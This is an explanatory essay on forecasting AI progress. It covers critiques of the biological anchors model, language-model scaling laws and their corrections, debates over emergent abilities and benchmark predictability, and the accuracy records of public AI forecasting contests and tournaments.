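Alexander is only partly right that the choice of anchor matters little. He reasons that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and that exponential growth quickly covers the differences. But at Cotra's growth rates, without her limits, each factor of ten in the compute requirement moves the date by 2.4 years, so a thousandfold error moves it by about seven years, as much as the error in compute growth does.

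Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new approach that was more than a steady improvement on the old one. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, people would probably discover something better first.

Cotra's defenders replied that her model is meant to give a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive, not to describe how it will arrive. They argued that training one enormous model is a brute-force method, and that better ideas could only bring AI sooner than the date when this method becomes affordable. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method on these grounds but agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for general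 readers, he also concedes that the model's many uncertain assumptions count against its reliability. Cotra thought the model gave too high a probability for early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low a probability for late ones, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

In *Biological Anchors External Review*, Lin questions even the upper limit. Evolution produced intelligence through a huge search, but to repeat that search, a developer would first have to specify a set of designs that contains a suitable one and is small enough to search, and nobody knows how to do that. An upper limit near 2050 would also be little help in judging whether AI is likely by 2030, which is what many readers wanted to know.

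The anchors can give awkward results. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers could train language models more efficiently by using smaller models and more data. Cotra had fixed the size of the AI model in her forecast by comparison with the brain, so the finding meant that model would need more data, which pushed her date later. Commenters on her 2022 update objected that a more efficient way to train models shouldn't delay AI, because developers could keep using the old way.

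The blogger Nostalgebraist complained instead that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. He added in passing that her algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image recognition, a point that turned out to matter more than his main argument. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and also expected faster algorithmic progress. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of ranges.

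Alexander writes that by 2026 no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had appeared, and AI had kept improving mostly through more compute and steadily better algorithms. He credits Cotra with betting on this. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, though for a different reason. In Alexander's view, correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have made the 2020 forecast very nearly right.

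But he counts 2030 as "right" because it matches what people in the field now expect. The regrading shows that the growth rates were too low, but the compute requirement remains untested because no transformative model exists yet. Sarma and colleagues note that compute-based models now put their central estimates in the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions and compare the predictions with outcomes.

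Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has recalled that he replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible and got a median of around 2030. A critic said that if the method could produce either 2030 or 2050, its results must reflect the user's intuition. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuition.

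## Scaling laws: predicting a language model before it is trained

Cotra had to guess how much compute a transformative model would need, because nobody had trained one. A company about to train a language model has an easier problem, because it can train much smaller models by the same method, measure them and extrapolate to the large one. It can then check the forecast when training ends, typically within months. Few forecasts about AI have such a short horizon or narrow target.

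Developers usually use scaling laws to predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln(p), which is 2.3 for a probability of 10%, 0.69 for 50% and zero for 100%. Developers average the loss over text they kept out of the training data.

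As training compute C grows, the loss falls along a power law:

L(C) = a · C^(−b) + c

The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is not perfectly predictable. Developers estimate a, b and c from small models. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above c by 10^(−b), so that part plotted against compute is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

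### The law of 2020 and its correction

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models that ranged in size from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to 1.5 billion. Loss fell smoothly as model size, the amount of text and compute increased, and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formula for compute had an exponent b of 0.050, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. It had no constant c, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

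They also worked out how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. Training takes about

C = 6 · N · D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore make the model 29 times larger but use just 3.5 times as much text.

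DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this advice two years later. The researchers trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow at the same rate, so 100 times the compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. One of their three methods, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) sets out in an attempt to replicate the study, was to fit the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

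The model size N that gives the lowest loss for a compute budget C grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, N and the amount of training data D both grow as C^½.

DeepMind then tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute budget as its earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on four times as much text as Gopher, or about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for Gopher and GPT-3. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, which was over seven points more than Gopher.

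Kaplan's curves fitted their data very well, but the advice based on them was still wrong. A scaling law predicts the results of one training method, and a competitor with the same compute may find a better method. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out that developers now often train small models on more text than recommended in the Chinchilla paper, because small models are cheaper to run.

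### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the power law, including the constant c, to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from the main run. OpenAI reports that the prediction had "high accuracy" and shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve, but gives no figure for the error.

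A "no change" baseline would have done badly over such a distance. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, 10,000 times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.63, so a forecast of no improvement would be 58% too high. A small error in the exponent matters much less, since an estimate of 0.045 would give a loss only about 5% too high. But that 5% difference in loss corresponds to a 2.5-fold difference in compute, so a forecast that looks very accurate about loss may be much less accurate about how much compute a developer needs.

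OpenAI also forecast something closer to a useful ability. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask for short Python programs, and a computer checks the answers by running them. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Averaged over a set of problems, it approximately followed

−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

The team fitted this to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They could use only problems that every model solved at least once, given enough attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. They left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered their predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one the report shows, and almost as accurate for the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

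OpenAI registered its forecasts in advance, which makes them much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But OpenAI also chose what to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the report omits GPT-4's size and training compute.

The same report describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. The model must judge whether someone made a good bet based on the odds, not the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a worse score for GPT-4, even with a perfect forecast of its loss.

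### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists many abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. LaMDA, a Google model, made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

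One of their cases shows how a lack of improvement with scale can mislead experts. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and no significant change of the kind the developers had suggested.

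*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The table assumes the loss per token halves at each step, and uses p = e^(−loss).

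| Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then climbs. On a test with 100 problems, the first model would probably score zero and look as if it couldn't do the task.

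Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

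Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where a discontinuity remains, and criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to detect emergence. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic would fall below their threshold, despite the obvious jump at the end.

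Chance in training can also matter. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous metric. In such a case, a perfect scaling law could still give only the probability that a particular run will succeed.

When the artefact argument applies, forecasters can predict the smooth quantity and convert it into a score. OpenAI did roughly this for HumanEval, using many attempts per problem and forecasting the logarithm of the pass rate. But people often care about the strict score. For example, someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from a model that gets four digits right instead of three if the answer is still wrong.

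### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests look simpler, since a model only has to choose one of a few options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the score's calculation step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the correct answer among everything it could write. The evaluator divides this by the total probability of the listed options, then checks whether the correct option has the largest share.

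Predicting whether a model will answer correctly therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%. A larger model might give them 20% and 25%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers compared the correct answer with the other listed options, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to make jumps in performance disappear, didn't restore the lost correlation, because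 the Brier score is smooth but still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Performance on many tasks does not follow a simple trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance fell with scale, went up and down, jumped, was too noisy or showed no trend. The trend could also depend on the experimental setup. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean law in one study but rose and fell in another that used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques might make such predictions reliable, and that the two studies behind their data might share unknown biases.

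Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated benchmark scores over a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. With an 18-point error, a model predicted to succeed at a task 50% of the time might actually succeed 68% of the time.

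### One capability factor from many benchmarks

A classical scaling law requires a series of models trained by one method, which only a well-funded developer can produce. Observational scaling laws use models that other people have already released. Researchers collect the models' benchmark scores and find the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most between models. Pimpale and colleagues treat this combination, called the first principal component, as a measure of general capability. In earlier work that they build on, it accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores.

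Ho and colleagues built their capability scale in a slightly different way, with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how steeply scores rise. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.28 for OpenAI's o1 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and s = 3, GPT-4 would score 4%, o1 25% and GPT-5 50%.

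The accuracy of a forecast depends on where the model is on this curve. If a forecaster underestimates capability by 0.2, the predicted score is about 15 points too low in the middle of the curve but only a few points near the bottom. Researchers also have little information about how difficult new benchmarks are, because most models score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty.

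A single number for general capability also leaves out specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability implied, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Pimpale and colleagues tested forecasts of this type on past data from 38 models and six benchmarks. They repeatedly fitted a method to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the leading models, in percentage points.

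| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Rating from users' votes | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General capability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The capability factor helped in both columns. Surprisingly, the release date did better than compute with either intermediate step, but a date also reflects improvements in algorithms. The researchers warn that these errors are noisy because there were few leading models. They later used release dates and users' ratings to forecast scores on agent benchmarks.

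Developers' work after pre-training affects a model's scores, so a law based only on pre-training compute cannot predict them without error. With a simple set of tools and prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. Further training can also change scores substantially while using little compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore focuses on the best score that models can attain with a given amount of pre-training compute, instead of the average.

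### Reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the successful kinds of attempts more likely. DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on it for R1-Zero, which was only 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour.) OpenAI used over ten times as much for o3 as for o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report these figures and ask whether the returns are predictable. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, R, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

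R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is again compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. At C_mid the model has made half of the possible gain. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's final method, it has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about ±0.02 on the ceiling of 0.61. However, the extrapolation covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's loss forecast covered a factor of 10,000. A second test, on a larger model, covered slightly less than a threefold increase.

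The ceiling also depends on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, so a developer who picks the early leader may choose badly. Fitting a curve helps avoid this mistake if training is stable and has gone far enough to show the ceiling.

All these predictions were for problems from the same collection as the training problems. Models trained on small batches kept improving on such problems while their scores on other benchmarks stagnated. Reinforcement learning thus has a gap similar to the one between loss and task performance.

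*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over a longer range, up to two orders of magnitude of compute, in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. Elo ratings were much easier to predict than average rewards. The agents were not language models, so the result doesn't show that a developer could make similar predictions for a coding assistant.

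Developers can also spend more compute when a model is answering. The simplest way is to let it try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so the share solved rises more slowly, and more attempts don't help with problems the model has no chance of solving. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) extends a law for training compute to predict pass rates on programming tasks under repeated sampling. Such predictions are useful when a program can test every answer, but for most other work someone still has to recognise the right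 one.

The effect of longer reasoning in a single attempt is harder to reduce to a formula. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing up to 32,000 tokens during training, instead of about 14,000, slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling, and their curve predicted the later results correctly. That supports extrapolation for a fixed reasoning limit, but a forecaster still doesn't know what limit developers will choose two years from now or how much reasoning users will pay for. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out inference compute.

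In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Outsiders have since lost much of the information they would need to make such predictions themselves. By 2025, developers no longer disclosed training compute for most leading models, so Pimpale and colleagues had to use release dates instead. Khatri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, published their code for fitting curves, but their longest run used a model with only eight billion parameters. Companies may well have excellent private records of predicting their own models, but outsiders cannot score those forecasts or use them to judge the companies' public claims about what comes next.

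## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, 2019 to 2025

Anyone can score forecasts registered in public, unlike AI companies' private predictions. Between 2019 and 2022, three organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts of AI progress. Forecasting the best score on a benchmark a year ahead is harder than OpenAI's task of predicting GPT-4's performance, because the score depends on what every developer tries. The contestants also had no smaller versions of next year's models to measure.

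### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions as well as single numbers.

One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems for which the model has to write the answer itself. Steinhardt had helped create it, and in 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. The other three were a video-recognition test, a version of the image-recognition test CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model, and MMLU.

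| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the result nine times out of ten. If four forecasts were well calibrated and independent, two or more would miss in this way about 5% of the time. On MATH, the forecasters did only slightly better than a forecast of no change, which would have been 43.4 points too low.

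The MATH result came from a single model, Google's Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. Google released it on the day the question resolved, as Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. Best scores rise in jumps, so the size of the error is partly luck. But the forecasters had also expected 52% in June 2025, and AI systems reached roughly that level three years early. A small change to the deadline would not remove that error.

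The forecasters may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

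Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Its members could enter any distribution. Even so, the 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores rose on other new benchmarks. The best score on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as much as scores later rose on MATH. When the contest opened, researchers had tried few models on MATH and had not yet asked them to write out their reasoning, so there was little reason to be confident that scores would stay low. The commenter admitted to benefiting from hindsight.

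According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts underestimated progress in these first forecasts as well. This is probably true, but the evidence is thin. Steinhardt had no registered predictions from other researchers and relied on informal conversations and his own surprise in 2021 at how high the forecast of 52% by 2025 was.

### The forecasts for 2023

In July 2022, after spending a meeting with his research group on the question, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for the following June. He encouraged other groups to do the same in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). The best scores were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. The combined Metaculus forecast was slightly better than his.

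Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated progress on MMLU, despite having an extra month of information. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining two published methods would give about 74%.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, also checked whether his reasoning had been right. For MATH he had listed possible improvements and thought they could easily add 14 points. By his count the actual gain was 18 points, and he estimated where it came from:

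- 8 points from training the model on its own worked solutions that had reached the correct answer
- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2 points from more training data
- minus 1 point from less specialised training on mathematics

He had expected most of these sources but had forgotten that future models would train on more data and had not considered that a new model might be worse in some respects. These estimates are his guesses, since OpenAI published few details about GPT-4, the model behind both results.

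The rules for what counted also affected the MATH result. The same researchers had a way of choosing between several answers that would have raised the result by about ten points, to close to 80%, but it used training data that the rules excluded. That may help explain why the last Metaculus forecast was too high, with a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7% (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*). By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code had reached 84.3%. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether that result should count, since students aren't allowed calculators in the original competitions.

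Steinhardt's success shows that someone who follows the field closely can forecast benchmarks a year ahead, but it covers only two results. The 2021 forecasters' predictions for MATH were unlikely to become accurate at later dates. They had expected a score of 52% in June 2025, but the later Metaculus median for that date was 97.2%.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. This set was much broader than Steinhardt's. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the site's combined forecasts as they stood when each question closed.

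Prieto looked at where each result fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and have the right width, a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the distribution. The results over all 69 questions were consistent with this, but that was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

| Category | Typical question | Forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Underestimated progress |
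| Compute | Total speed of the TOP500 supercomputers | Overestimated progress |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Overestimated progress |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, possibly by chance |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in the activity around them. Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark indicators mattered much. Most supercomputers on the TOP500 list run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI, and the number of new papers over six months depends on when conferences have their deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon after, so this record is weak evidence of how well people forecast the economic effects of later models.

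For accuracy, Prieto used a logarithmic score. It compares the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result with the density from an even spread over the allowed range:

score = log(forecast density at the result / even-spread density)

A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible results scores zero, and higher scores are better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about quantities and dates. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical tournament forecast gave the actual result about twice the probability density of an even spread, compared with almost nine times for the site as a whole. About 30% of the tournament forecasts scored below zero.

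The lower score doesn't prove that people are worse at forecasting AI, because it also depends on how wide a range the question's author allowed. A wider range lets forecasters earn easy points by ruling out absurd values. In an earlier set of AI questions on Metaculus, forecasts by top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on the 11 questions about quantities or dates. Those forecasters may have been better or had easier questions.

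Prieto found no sign that longer horizons led to worse scores, but the data could not rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the change in score per unit of time ran from −0.002 to +0.002. If the unit is a day, which seems likely, the score could fall by up to 0.73 per year, enough to eliminate the forecasters' advantage over an even spread. The resolved questions also mostly had horizons of under a year or about two years, so they provide little evidence about longer ones.

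A paper appearing a day too early or too late did not explain the largest errors. When forecasters expected too much, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th, so they were overconfident as well as too optimistic. Adding more forecasters didn't help, although every question already had at least 25.

### Is 0.207 near chance?

Metaculus's performance on yes-no questions about AI is also disputed. In early 2023 a critic called it "near chance". Metaculus replied that the critic's figure, a Brier score of 0.237, came from only a small subset of the questions, and that the score for all 64 resolved questions was 0.207.

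One way to interpret these numbers is to imagine a well-calibrated forecaster who is equally confident about every question. If this forecaster is right with probability p, the average Brier score is p(1 − p).

| Forecast | Brier score | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Community forecast, critic's subset | 0.237 | 61% |
| Community forecast, all 64 questions | 0.207 | 71% |
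| Metaculus's weighted forecast, all 64 questions | 0.182 | 76% |

An accuracy of 71% is clearly better than chance, so Metaculus is right about the full set. The weighted forecast did better still. It gives more weight to forecasters with good records and moves the combined probability further from 50%, to correct for groups being too cautious.

Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to show whether the community was well calibrated. A forecast of 50% is also a very easy baseline to beat, because many yes-no questions ask whether something unusual will happen. A forecaster who always answered 20% might do quite well, but Metaculus didn't compare the community with one.

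The choice of score explains some of the remaining disagreement. Prieto wrote that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" on questions about quantities, while Metaculus reported that its forecasts on a larger, overlapping set of questions were much better than an even spread. Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which can't get worse than 1 however confident the forecaster was. The logarithmic score has no such limit, so a few confident misses can make the average much worse. Metaculus staff acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions.

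### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and some about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The institute rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts, according to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The last forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

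By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The AI questions covered performance on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts). Another was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

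| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the Olympiad forecast as the answer to a yes-no question, the Brier scores are

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955

experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would have earned by always answering 50%. They are fairly close even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the other group did, because the Brier score does little to separate forecasters who all thought an event very unlikely.

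The other forecasts were better than their probabilities suggest. These appear to be the chances forecasters gave that AI would score at least as well as it did. Because the threshold is the actual result, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% on such probabilities, not close to 100%. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY therefore puts the result near the middle of their distribution. Only the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad was below 5%, which puts the result outside their central 90% interval.

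However, all eight probabilities are below 50%, so both groups were too pessimistic on every benchmark. A rough test is to multiply each group's four probabilities and calculate how often a well-calibrated forecaster would get a product that small. If the questions are independent, this would happen about 0.8% of the time with the superforecasters' probabilities and 13% of the time with the experts'. By this test, the superforecasters were very probably biased, while the experts may just have been unlucky.

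But the questions weren't independent. Better language models raised the scores on all of them, so anyone who underestimated those models would have missed on all four. In the extreme case, the four results amount to one surprise, and one outcome with a probability of 10% or 25% is unremarkable. Steinhardt's contest adds less evidence than it seems to, because it covered the same years and two of the same benchmarks. These contests show that most forecasters underestimated one wave of progress, and that a few of the misses were very large, but not whether forecasters would underestimate the next wave.

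They also provide little evidence that experts are better than superforecasters at predicting AI. When progress is fast, whoever expects the most of it will look best. The tournament's climate questions show how this can go wrong:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
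| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The forecasters showed no general tendency to underestimate new technology.

Steinhardt also noticed that the superforecasters relied heavily on the latest news. Their first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, barely above what Minerva scored at about the time they made those forecasts. They raised their forecasts in the later stages. The experts may have done better at first simply because they had already heard about Minerva.

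### Simple baselines and pooled forecasts

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

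Yet individual participants failed to beat two mechanical baselines, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, thinking hard improves a forecast little, while expecting something dramatic can make it much worse. This result covers all subjects, but "no change" would have been a very poor forecast for the AI benchmarks. For the Olympiad, it would have been a probability of 0%, with a Brier score of 1, slightly worse than the superforecasters' score.

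The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat a forecast that extended the existing trend.

The reason is easiest to see with averages. Suppose that each forecaster's error is a bias b that everyone shares plus an independent personal error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

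b² + σ²/n

Pooling forecasts reduces personal errors but not the shared bias. If the shared bias is 3 points and personal errors are typically 10 points, one person's forecast typically misses by 10.4 points, and the average of 25 people's forecasts by 3.6. If the shared bias is 20 points, pooling reduces the typical error only from 22.4 points to 20.1. Steinhardt's first contest was close to the second case, since the combined forecast of more than 60 people still missed the MATH score by almost 38 points. A planner should prefer a pooled forecast to one person's, but agreement within the pool doesn't rule out a large error.

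### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower risks than the least accurate quarter. The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-range predictions to trust. If the people who forecast best over three years had also agreed about the risks by 2100, that would have been some reason to believe them.

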